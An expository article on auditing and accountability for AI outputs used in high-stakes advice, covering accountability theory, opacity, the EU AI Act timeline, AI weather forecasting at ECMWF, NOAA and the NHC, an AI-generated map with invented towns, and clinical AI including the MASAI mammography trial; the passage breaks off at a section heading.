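# Auditing and Accountability for AI Outputs Used in High-Stakes Expert Advice

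## What auditing and accountability mean for AI advice

Doctors, weather forecasters, lawyers and consultants now base part of their advice on the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as forecasts, risk scores, marked-up scans and drafted text. An audit of such a system is an independent, evidence-based examination of what it did and whether it was fit for that use. Accountability concerns who must answer for the result, and to whom. Both ideas are much older than AI, but they become harder to apply when nobody involved can explain how the system produced its output.

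In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man with a fever comes into an emergency department in the evening. The hospital's software reads his record and shows a low risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor, who has eleven other patients waiting, sends him home. He returns the next night in septic shock, and his family asks why the hospital let him go.

Several parties contributed to that decision. The developer, meaning the body that builds or supplies the system, chose the training data and what the model would predict. The deployer, here the hospital, bought the software, connected it to its records and set the score above which an alarm sounds. The doctor read the score, looked at the man and decided. The score became AI advice when the doctor used it, because AI advice is an AI output that an expert uses in advising or deciding for someone else. The patient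 bore the result but saw none of this process. Weather forecasting has a similar chain. A company or research centre trains a model, a national weather service runs it, a forecaster on shift decides whether to issue a warning, and a harbour master closes the port or leaves it open.

Proposals for dividing responsibility along this chain mostly agree. The framework in *AI liability* (Becker's Hospital Review) makes developers responsible for design, data, performance claims and known limitations. Health systems are responsible for what they buy, for training staff and for local validation, which means testing a system on their own cases. Clinicians are responsible for appropriate use, for checking in proportion to the risk, and for documenting when they rely on an output or override it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that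 an American Medical Association brief also gave physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities.

Practice is less settled. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, yet *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 22 studies and the federal rules for hospital AI, found that unclear accountability was one of four main gaps. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI. The phrase slightly overstates the problem, and Agyei adds that some law does exist. But it is often unclear who should validate, monitor and correct a system, and evidence that they do so is often missing.

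### Who answers to whom

The definition of accountability that best fits this chain comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote about European Union officials. The word had come to mean little more than good governance, so Bovens defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a superior, an inspectorate or a professional body, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

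For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is enough to separate giving an account from volunteering information. Someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who can only publish findings still counts, because a parliament may act on them. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability. A hospital that posts its sepsis software's accuracy on a website is not accountable for the figures until a particular body can question it about them.

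The definition also means that the actor has to be one of the people or organisations behind the software, rather than the software itself. A model can output reasons alongside its score, but it has no duty to give them and no licence, salary or reputation to lose.

Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which covers any means of directing conduct, including orders and rules set in advance. The hospital exercises control when it tests the sepsis model before buying it, and is held accountable when it has to explain to an inspector, after the man's collapse, why it relied on that test. Expecting an inspection probably leads the hospital to test the model better, because people prepare for questions they expect.

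Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what in a large organisation, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the whole organisation as one actor, hold the person at the top accountable, or judge each individual on their own part. Bovens thinks the individual approach is morally the most adequate, and disciplinary tribunals already use it for medical errors. AI makes this approach harder to apply because a tribunal can establish what a doctor did with an AI system's low score, but perhaps no witness can explain why the score was low.

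The actor has the opposite problem, many eyes, because different forums apply different standards to the same conduct. Agyei distinguishes four kinds of accountability in clinical AI, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, define closely matching layers. Applied to the man with sepsis, they look like this:

| Kind | Who asks | What they want to know | What may follow |
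|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Peers, a disciplinary tribunal | Did the doctor examine the man competently, check the score and document the decision? | Censure, loss of a licence |
| Institutional | The hospital's own managers and board | Why this software and this alarm threshold, and who was watching its performance? | New procedures, withdrawal of the software |
| Regulatory | A device regulator or health inspectorate | Did developer and hospital meet the duties that the rules attach to such a system? | Fines, an order to take it off the market |
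| Legal | A court | Whose fault, or which defective product, caused the harm? | Compensation |

Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, belongs only in the last row. Fault rules and product liability law govern it, but coverage is uneven. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a World Health Organization survey found only four countries in the European region with liability standards for AI errors.

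The kinds of accountability in the table can lead to different findings about the same case. A tribunal may clear the doctor because any competent colleague would have trusted the score, while the hospital's board finds that nobody had checked the software for two years. Xu and colleagues see a mismatch because formal accountability remains concentrated on the individual physician, who did not design the system, cannot fully inspect it and cannot govern it alone. For a public weather service, the table would also need a row for political accountability, which is part of Bovens's scheme. Officials answer to a minister and the minister to parliament, and they are quite likely to have to answer for a missed storm in this way.

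### Auditability, and why outputs are opaque

All of these forums need evidence. A system is auditable if it and its records let someone else later establish what it did and whether it was fit for that use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, which people often confuse with it. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, while explainability means making its workings understandable to humans. Auditability is the capacity for independent evaluation against standards fixed beforehand, and it depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs.

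A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the hospital stored the model's version, the data it received, the score, the time and what the doctor did next. An auditor could rerun the case, change the man's temperature to see whether the score moves, and try the same version on last year's patients, all without understanding the model's internals. An explainable system can also be impossible to audit. If the hospital had used a simple points chart that any nurse could follow but kept no record of the values entered, nobody could have audited how the chart was used that evening.

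Verma and colleagues count the complexity of modern models among the main technical barriers to auditing, along with poor documentation and a lack of standard tools and measures. Opacity, meaning that the people relying on an output cannot tell how the system produced it, still makes auditing harder. How far anyone can remove it depends on its source, and Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three.

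Secrecy is the form of opacity that disclosure can remove. When a company or state withholds the code, training data or test results, a rule or contract can require it to release them. Confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor may be enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, since a specific forum can then ask questions.

Lack of technical skill is a different obstacle. A hospital board without it would learn almost nothing from the complete source code of its sepsis model. Disclosure helps only if the board trains its staff to read the code or hires someone independent of the developer who can.

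Burrell's remaining source of opacity is machine learning itself and the scale at which it must work to be useful. A model's behaviour comes from very large numbers of values that training has adjusted together, and few of them correspond to anything a doctor or meteorologist would recognise as a reason. An expert can inspect every value and still be unable to say why a particular patient scored low. Xu and colleagues point out that a clinician needs to know what evidence supports a recommendation, where it came from, and the system's limits and intended use, but rarely needs the parameters. A developer can supply much of this information even when the model's internals remain obscure.

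Institutions can also become harder to scrutinise when they adopt AI, whatever the developer discloses. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay on an academic blog, argues that large language models (systems that generate text) replace steps in administrative and production work that people could previously inspect, and that organisations then redesign the process around the model. If a consultancy once had a junior analyst build a spreadsheet and a manager check it, and a model now writes the conclusion directly, the intermediate work that a reviewer might have examined no longer exists, and publishing the model's weights would not restore it.

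Human experts can be opaque too. An experienced doctor often recognises an illness before being able to say how. United Nations University's *Rational opacity* concedes that AI replaces one form of opacity with another, but argues that the change matters because people can question and appeal a human judgment, whereas they have little practical chance to contest any of the millions of decisions an algorithm makes each day. This argument is persuasive for automated decisions but weaker for advice, where an expert still stands between the output and the person affected and can be questioned about it. AI is also easier to examine in one respect, provided the right records exist. An auditor can then rerun the system on an altered case a thousand times, which no one can do with a doctor's past judgment.

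### How soon the truth arrives

Auditors also need something to compare the output with, and here the kinds of AI advice differ greatly.

Numerical forecasts are relatively easy to audit. If a model predicts 18 degrees and 12 millimetres of rain for tomorrow, anyone with a thermometer and a rain gauge can check the prediction by tomorrow night. Publishing the forecast or acting on it does not change the weather, so the check remains valid. Meteorologists call the systematic comparison of forecasts with outcomes "verification". Probabilistic forecasts take longer to verify. To test a 70% chance of rain, one has to collect many days with that forecast and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. Severe floods are rare, so evidence about how well they are forecast builds up slowly. Advice based on a forecast is harder to judge than the forecast itself, because whether closing a port was sensible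 depends on costs as well as the weather.

Feedback on risk scores and image findings is slower and less complete. Xu and colleagues give "sepsis risk of 78%" as a typical output of traditional clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Checking such a score takes many cases, as it does for a forecast chance of rain, but the score can also change the outcome it predicts. If doctors give early antibiotics to everyone with a high score and few of those patients develop sepsis, the score may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked, and an auditor cannot tell which from the outcomes alone. For scans, a biopsy can show within days whether a suspicious shadow is a tumour, but patients with a clear result seldom have one, so a missed tumour may surface years later at another hospital.

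An audit can also go wrong by checking outputs against the wrong measure of truth. Agyei's cases include a cost-based risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. Such a tool can predict spending accurately and still be wrong about who is ill. Conteh and colleagues cite the underlying research, which found that Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected for extra care, and that correcting the bias would have raised that share to 46.5%.

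Generated text is the hardest to check, because a page of it contains many claims of different kinds. A nurse can check the drug dose in a draft discharge summary against the chart in a minute, but only later events can test the statement that the patient's chest pain was probably muscular, and they may never settle it. If the summary omits something, there is nothing on the page to check. Similarly, a reader can check whether a judgment cited in a legal draft exists, but the soundness of the argument may go untested if the dispute settles out of court.

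Fluency may make matters worse. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a complete, well-written account of a case fixes the doctor's view before the doctor has begun to think independently, so the doctor reviews the system's reasoning instead of developing their own. The hypothesis is related to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that should lead one to reject it) and still needs direct tests. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* examines online discussions in which clinicians worried about AI-drafted notes. One warned colleagues about hallucinations, which are things the model made up: "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility". Another pointed out that workplaces that reward productivity discourage proofreading.

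### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns part of this into binding duties. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, including risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product that requires third-party assessment, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

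Medical devices fall under the later date if they require third-party assessment, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. The National Law Review also names them among the products concerned. Hospitals already work under the existing medical device rules, and *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that the AI Act's duties will be added to these in 2028. Those duties may be lighter than the original text suggests, because the amendment tells the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be reduced. Systems already on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must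 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Xu and colleagues note that a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults informally may fall outside the medical device rules.

Public weather forecasting does not appear to be in the high-risk category. Neither Verma and colleagues' summary of the high-risk areas nor the National Law Review's mentions it. The nearest entry is critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport. A weather model might qualify under that entry if a grid operator made it a safety component of the network, but a forecast for the general public would not obviously qualify. After a missed storm warning, a European weather service is therefore more likely to face questions from its minister than from an AI regulator.

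## How weather services use AI forecasts

If a minister asks why a weather service missed a storm, the service has to retrace the steps it took from atmospheric measurements to warnings. AI has mainly changed one of these steps, computing the future weather, and the big forecasting centres still run the older method alongside AI. People can intervene at some steps, while others run unmonitored.

### From observation to warning

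The process starts with observations from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. Forecasters can influence this step by requesting more data. In September 2025, hurricanes Humberto and Imelda were close enough to affect each other's paths, and model forecasts of Imelda's path diverged. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* describes how American forecasters had a jet circle both storms on a single flight, which they had never done before, to collect more measurements for the models.

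Weather observations leave gaps, especially over the oceans. Data assimilation fills them by blending the observations with a recent short-range forecast, normally from a physics-based model, which predicts the atmosphere by solving physical equations. The result, called the analysis, is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Software produces an analysis several times a day, and forecast models normally start from it without a forecaster's approval.

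The physics-based model and the AI weather model usually start from this same estimate, but the AI model predicts from patterns learned in past weather data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation of 35 countries, runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Pinnington (2026) explains in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* that AIFS predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next six hours, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

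Nobody inspects the steps between input and forecast in either AIFS or the physics-based model. The physics-based model's equations keep rain, cloud and wind consistent with one another, but AIFS has no such hard constraints. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, a public list of faults, mentions forecasts of rain without cloud.

The list also records a fault in AIFS, which went into operation in February 2025. The model began to predict rain day after day at certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure and clear skies. The false rain was often 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. Pinnington attributes the fault to an upgrade of the physics-based system, which changed the soil moisture values in the analysis, and to a false link AIFS had learned in training, that wet soil leads to rain as well as rain to wet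 soil. ECMWF retrained the model with the weight on soil moisture cut by a factor of 100, and the false rain disappeared in the version released that July. Tests before launch would probably have missed the problem because the soil moisture values had not yet changed.

A similar problem arose in 2026, this time after an upstream improvement. In *ECMWF Updates* (2026), a set of talks by Mike Sleigh and colleagues, Tony McNally, the centre's head of Earth system assimilation, reported that a new version of the physics-based system gave a more accurate analysis, but AIFS forecasts that started from it became significantly worse. The remedy was again retraining. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that they had only five months of trial data from the new system, and got better results by mixing these with older data than by finishing the training on the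 new data alone. The retrained model recovered most of its skill, but its errors for Arctic surface temperature were still up to 30% larger than before when they scored it against the analysis. The loss was less evident when they scored it against observations.

Both episodes are cases of drift, a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in the cases, the data or the system itself. They also mean that an investigator needs to know which version of the analysis was used, as well as which version of the AI model ran.

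A single forecast gives no idea of how wrong it might be, so centres run an ensemble, which is many forecasts from slightly different starting points or with slightly different models. If nearly all of them bring a storm ashore in the same place, the forecaster can be more confident. AI models run so quickly that ensembles could grow from dozens of forecasts to thousands. But runs of the same model are not independent, because they share whatever errors it learned in training. An ensemble can also spread too widely. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the AIFS ensemble does this for several variables, including temperature about 1.5 kilometres up between days two and eight, so a forecaster who relied on that spread would be less confident than the model's record justifies.

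The forecaster then has to turn all this into one forecast by a deadline. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe the routine at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). A forecast cycle that begins at 12:00 universal time ends with publication at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the main American physics-based model does not arrive until about 16:00. Software therefore shifts the 06:00 run so that its predicted position for 12:00 matches the storm's actual position. It does this automatically for any late model whose last run is no more than 12 hours old. Anyone reconstructing the decision would need to know that the line on the forecaster's screen may be an adjusted version of an older forecast.

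Public warnings and forecast maps are even further removed from the models. The NHC issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge on the coast, and a warning about 36 hours before. It sizes the cone around a storm's predicted track so that two-thirds of its own track errors over the past five years would have fallen inside. The cone's width therefore reflects the record of the official forecasts and does not change with the spread of the AI ensemble for the current storm. The NHC also supplies forecasts to nearly 30 countries, but each country's weather service decides which warnings to issue.

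### The systems now in operation

In December 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, put three AI-based systems into operation. They run alongside its physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) and that model's ensemble version, GEFS. The systems' developers, Wang, Cui and colleagues, built the first by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast model on NOAA's and ECMWF's analyses (*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025).

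| System | Output | Computing cost | Reported skill | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | One forecast, to 16 days | About 0.3% of the GFS | Generally better than the GFS | Better tracks at five to six days, somewhat worse intensity |
| AIGEFS | 31 forecasts, to 16 days | About 9% of GEFS at the same resolution | Comparable to GEFS, or up to a day better | Still under development |
| HGEFS | The 31 AI forecasts plus the 31 from GEFS, to 10 days | Both ensembles have to run | Better than either ensemble alone | Better tracks, worse intensity than GEFS |

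The figures for forecast improvement and computing savings both need care. Wang and colleagues rated the AI ensemble as comparable to GEFS in October 2025, but two months later NOAA's announcement, carried in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), credited it with an extra 18 to 24 hours of useful forecast. Outsiders can track performance on NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, a public page of running scores for both ensembles. The savings in computing are real, but Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the NOAA centre that builds the models, told CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy* that they don't include the computing used for training.

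The hybrid's success is perhaps the most useful result for anyone deciding how far to rely on AI. The two kinds of model tend to make different errors, so combining their forecasts cancels some of the errors. NOAA's best ensemble therefore needs its expensive physics-based half, and not only because the AI half takes its starting conditions from it.

Hurricane intensity is the AI models' common weakness, and ECMWF's list of faults helps explain it. ECMWF trained AIFS Single, the version that makes one forecast at a time, to minimise the average squared error, which favours smooth fields. A sharp peak of wind in slightly the wrong place counts as an error both where it is forecast and where it should have been, while a blurred peak produces a smaller error. The grid is also coarse, with points about 28 kilometres apart, and a hurricane's strongest winds can occupy a narrower ring. NOAA's AI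 models use about the same grid spacing.

ECMWF has gone furthest in putting AI models into routine use. Its AIFS Single model became operational in February 2025, and it added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026 it replaced both with version 2, which also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover, and upgraded its physics-based system on the same day (ECMWF, 2026). Sleigh had tentatively scheduled a third version for the last quarter of 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the Miami station's hurricane specialist rated the AI forecasts of storm strength as worse than simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error in storm strength to a third in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applied only to the single forecast. In September the ensemble, which professional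 forecasters find more useful, still had no correction.

Kirstine Dale, chief AI officer at the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, said in March 2026 that AI-based forecasts must be "verified, transparent and demonstrably fit for purpose" before operational use. In the Met Office's *‘AI enables collaboration at a deeper level’*, which reports the remark, she named no AI model that had met this condition. The panel she sat on favoured running AI and physics-based systems together in the coming years. British forecasters can still look at AIFS forecasts because ECMWF publishes the charts.

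### How the National Hurricane Center took up AI guidance

The NHC treated AI models much as it treats any new forecasting aid. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the centre and its partners tested the models against past and current storms before anyone used them for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began to use the AI models as guidance alongside the older ones. Google DeepMind had developed one of the AI models, a hurricane model, directly with the NHC and researchers at Colorado State University.

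The change was still quick. Cangialosi and colleagues report that 2025 was the first season with AI models in the centre's real-time operations, that many of the models were still under active development, and that output from some did not reliably arrive on time. DeepMind's model was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters were therefore learning the model's strengths in the same months that they began to rely on it.

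In October 2025, the winds steering Hurricane Melissa were weak, and models gave conflicting forecasts. Some showed it hitting Haiti as a weak storm, while others showed it strengthening and turning towards Jamaica. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a discussion with each forecast, in which the forecaster explains the choices behind it. Several of the discussions for Melissa show how forecasters weighed the AI output.

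In one forecast discussion, a National Hurricane Center forecaster noted that the average track of DeepMind's ensemble had jumped from the north-east side of the models' range to the south-west side, while two regional hurricane models had moved the opposite way. The forecaster shifted the official track only slightly south. In another, a forecaster reported that every forecast in DeepMind's ensemble made Melissa at least a Category 4 hurricane, on a scale that ends at 5, and treated the timing as the main uncertainty. In a third, the center placed the track towards the eastern side of the range expressly to give weight to DeepMind's and ECMWF's AI models, because these had performed best so far that season.

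The NHC kept the shift in the first of these small as a matter of policy. Local 10 explains that the NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, since an evacuation is hard to plan around a track that swings every six hours. Forecasts from DeepMind's model can change sharply from one run to the next even when they are accurate. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, the model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted track shifted erratically before settling on the eastward turn, while the official forecast moved there gradually.

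The National Hurricane Center's forecasts of Hurricane Melissa were very good. Five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, the center predicted a Category 4 hurricane with winds of 125 knots over western Jamaica. It forecast a Category 5 landfall nearly three days ahead, and Melissa came ashore on 28 October with winds of 160 knots. The hurricane killed 45 people and did $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica, according to Reinhart's preliminary figures.

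It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa’s historic* (2026) states that its model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead, and close to 100% three days ahead. The official five-day forecast was one category lower, so the forecasters seem to have been cautious about relying on the model, which turned out to be right. But developers naturally write about the storms their models forecast well. Hogsett agrees that the AI models identified Melissa's likely track and intensity very early, but adds that traditional models did better in other cases and that the centre does not like to judge a tool by one storm. The forecasters also had aircraft data and physics-based hurricane models, and nobody can rerun that week without the AI to see what they would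 have forecast. DeepMind's model has kept its lead since, and in early September 2026 its track forecasts were more accurate than even the official ones.

DeepMind trained its model on a specialised dataset of tropical cyclones as well as on global weather, and the model predicts cyclone intensity far better than general-purpose AI models do. Poor intensity forecasts are therefore a fault of particular models and their training, not of AI forecasting in general.

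None of this explains why a model predicts that a storm will strengthen rapidly. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in the historical record that are too subtle for a person to extract. Hogsett says research to help forecasters understand why a model produced its output is still under way, and expects a more complete answer in a few years. In the Melissa discussions, the forecaster's stated reason for giving weight to the AI tracks was the models' record that season. That reason is legitimate, and anybody can check it against the scores, but it concerns the models' reliability and would have been the same whatever tracks they had produced. With a physics-based model, a forecaster can at least ask whether the simulated winds and pressures physically explain the track.

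### The map with invented towns

On Saturday 3 January 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*), the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie in Idaho on social media. The map gave a place called "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the area of larger gusts. Neither town exists, and several other names were wrong. The agency confirmed to the Washington Post (Mellen, 2026, *‘Whata Bod’*) that a local office had used generative AI to make the base map, and said that staff had corrected it quickly. The post came down on Monday, the day the newspaper called.

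An earlier graphic from the Rapid City office in South Dakota contained misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, although the agency did not confirm that AI had made it. The agency said that AI was not commonly used for public-facing content but was not prohibited.

The checks that catch a bad forecast model would not have caught this map, because verification tests the wind forecast and not the place names. A gauge at Camas Prairie could have shown that the 10% was well judged without revealing that the town on the map did not exist. A new model also runs beside an established one for months before forecasters rely on it, so that they notice when the two disagree. The office made this map for a single post and had nothing to compare it with. John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, said that it has a rigorous process for testing products before they become operational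 and a policy of labelling experimental ones. He attributed the missing experimental label to an oversight. That may be right, but staff can easily overlook the policy at the end of a shift if they must first recognise a picture as an experimental product, particularly in an agency that had lost hundreds of people in a year.

It needed a much simpler check than any of these. Someone could have compared the names with an ordinary map, or drawn the forecast on an existing base map without using AI.

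Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, doubted that anyone would use generative AI for a forecast with direct consequences for public safety. He may well be right about forecasters' habits, but the agency had described no rule that would prevent such use. In June 2026, *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)*, from NOAA's modelling office (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026), stated that NOAA's rules for generative tools require human oversight and final approval. The passage refers to text and software, which arguably do not include forecast maps.

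Gloninger also pointed out that a botched graphic isn't evidence about the quality of the AI weather models, which are a different technology. The public may not make that distinction, since both come from the same agency and are called "AI".

### Services without a model of their own

AI models are an opportunity for the many national weather services that cannot afford a supercomputer. Andrew Tupper, who heads early warning services at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, advised Pacific services in September 2026 to use the technology without trusting it blindly. In Fiji Sun's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026), he says that detailed rainfall forecasts for Fiji's mountains, for example, may now be possible because an AI model needs less power and cheaper hardware. His main technical worry is that AI is poor at recognising junk data and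 can turn it into a completely unrealistic forecast.

Tupper is blunt about responsibility: "You can't take AI to court." The WMO wants governments to name the agency responsible for each kind of warning and keep that agency at the centre of the warning process, so that a village in the path of a cyclone does not get contradictory messages from five apps. A small weather service that adopts a foreign model is therefore still accountable for the warning, even though it did not help build the model.

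A weather service can still check a good deal, beginning with which analysis the model starts from and whether that analysis has changed since the developer last trained the model. ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models* found that when GraphCast was started from ECMWF's new 2026 analysis, it became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia and its errors there grew, while Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, hardly changed. A reassuring result for one model therefore doesn't show that another is unaffected. ECMWF has also stopped running outside models in real time, so a service that relied on those forecasts has had to find another source.

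The developers' own lists of faults are free and unusually frank. ECMWF reports that AIFS Single underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones and cannot represent very local extremes of rain on mountain slopes, two of the hazards that matter most to a forecaster on a Pacific island. For the ensemble, it warns of unphysical patterns over high ground beyond ten days. ECMWF's public page for the ensemble, *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), sets out its training data, evaluation and known limitations.

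Published scores are mostly averages over large regions, and a model that does well over the northern hemisphere can still do badly in one valley. A small service can find this out only through local validation, which means comparing past forecasts with readings from its own stations over at least a season or two. For some services this is the hardest part. Tupper says that the Pacific still struggles to collect and share enough reliable observations, and that some places have weather stations whose data go nowhere.

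## How hospitals and clinicians use AI advice

A hospital doctor may get four or five kinds of AI output in a single shift. Software might put the morning's scans in order, sound an alarm about a patient on the ward, answer a typed question about a drug, and draft the note on a patient who has just left. Each product takes over a different part of the doctor's work, which affects how much an investigator could later learn by asking the doctor.

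### Five kinds of clinical AI

| What the AI does | What the clinician sees | What usually stays hidden | Who makes the final entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks or marks scans | A risk score, a place in the queue, marks on suspicious areas | Why the scan scored high or low | The radiologist who reads the scan |
| Raises alerts | An alarm or score for one patient | How the model weighed the record, and which patients fell just below the threshold | The doctor or nurse who responds |
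| Answers medical questions | A few paragraphs, perhaps with references | Which sources the model passed over | The doctor, who may not record having asked |
| Drafts notes and letters | Text that looks finished | What the model left out or added | The clinician who signs the draft |
| Carries out tasks | A completed action, or a notice of it | The steps in between | Possibly the software itself |

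Clinicians often cannot see what an AI tool has left out. Doctors can recheck a patient who set off an alarm, but nobody rechecks a patient who missed the threshold by one point. A doctor who opens the guideline cited in an answer may not know that a newer one exists. Omissions are easier to catch in AI-drafted notes if the doctor reads them before signing, because the doctor was in the room and can compare the text with what the patient said.

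The last row differs from the others because the action may go ahead without a person's approval. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, sort clinical AI on a scale from A0 to A4, mainly by who authorises what happens to the patient. At A0 the software only supplies information, at A1 it gives advice, and at A2 it prepares an order that a clinician must approve for that patient. At A3 it acts within set limits without case-by-case approval, and at A4 it manages care over time and adapts as it goes.

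Liu and Liu assign a level to each task in its own setting, so one product can have several levels. An assistant that summarises a patient's record is at A0. If it also fills in a repeat prescription for a doctor to approve with a click, it is at A2 for that task. The doctor remains in charge at both A1 and A2, but at A1 the doctor has to write the order. At A2, a doctor in a hurry can approve the order without much thought, so Liu and Liu require the approval to be explicit and informed.

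### A tested division of labour in Swedish breast screening

The clearest evidence on how to divide clinical work between people and AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening in Sweden. Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The trial compared this double reading with an arrangement in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

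The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women and later excluded 19. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, who had all joined between April 2021 and December 2022. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with higher scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to examine.

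| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| The same, for women with extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first three rows come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and the last from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial's main measure was the rate of these cancers, which is a demanding test because it counts what the readers missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI than with double reading. The difference was not statistically significant, but it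 was enough to show that screening with AI was no worse, which is what the researchers designed the trial to test.

The gain in sensitivity looks much more impressive because it reflects the extra cancers found at screening as well as the fall in interval cancers. The interval rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. Together with the sensitivities, they imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Many of the other 65 or so were probably tumours that a later screening would have found, and finding them sooner may well have helped. Some may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. The sensitivity figure alone cannot separate these cases. More encouragingly, the AI group also had fewer interval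 cancers with unfavourable characteristics.

People still read every mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* repeats earlier results from the trial that put the cut in reading work at 44%, though its headline misstates the main finding. Double reading takes two readings per scan, so a 44% cut leaves about 1.1, and only about one scan in eight can have had a second reader. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers said the results potentially justify using AI to relieve radiologists, who could then focus on other clinical tasks.

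The arrangement relies most heavily on the single radiologist who reads a low-scoring scan. If the software misses a tumour, the scan may lose both its second reader and its warning marks, and the remaining reader may be reassured by the low score. The trial's figures include the harm from such misses, because the researchers counted the cancers that surfaced later. The figures do not cover a new version of the software, or a hospital that sets a different score for calling in the second reader. The last women joined in December 2022 and the full results were published in January 2026, so a hospital that wanted the same evidence about an update would have to wait about three years.

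### What doctors mostly use

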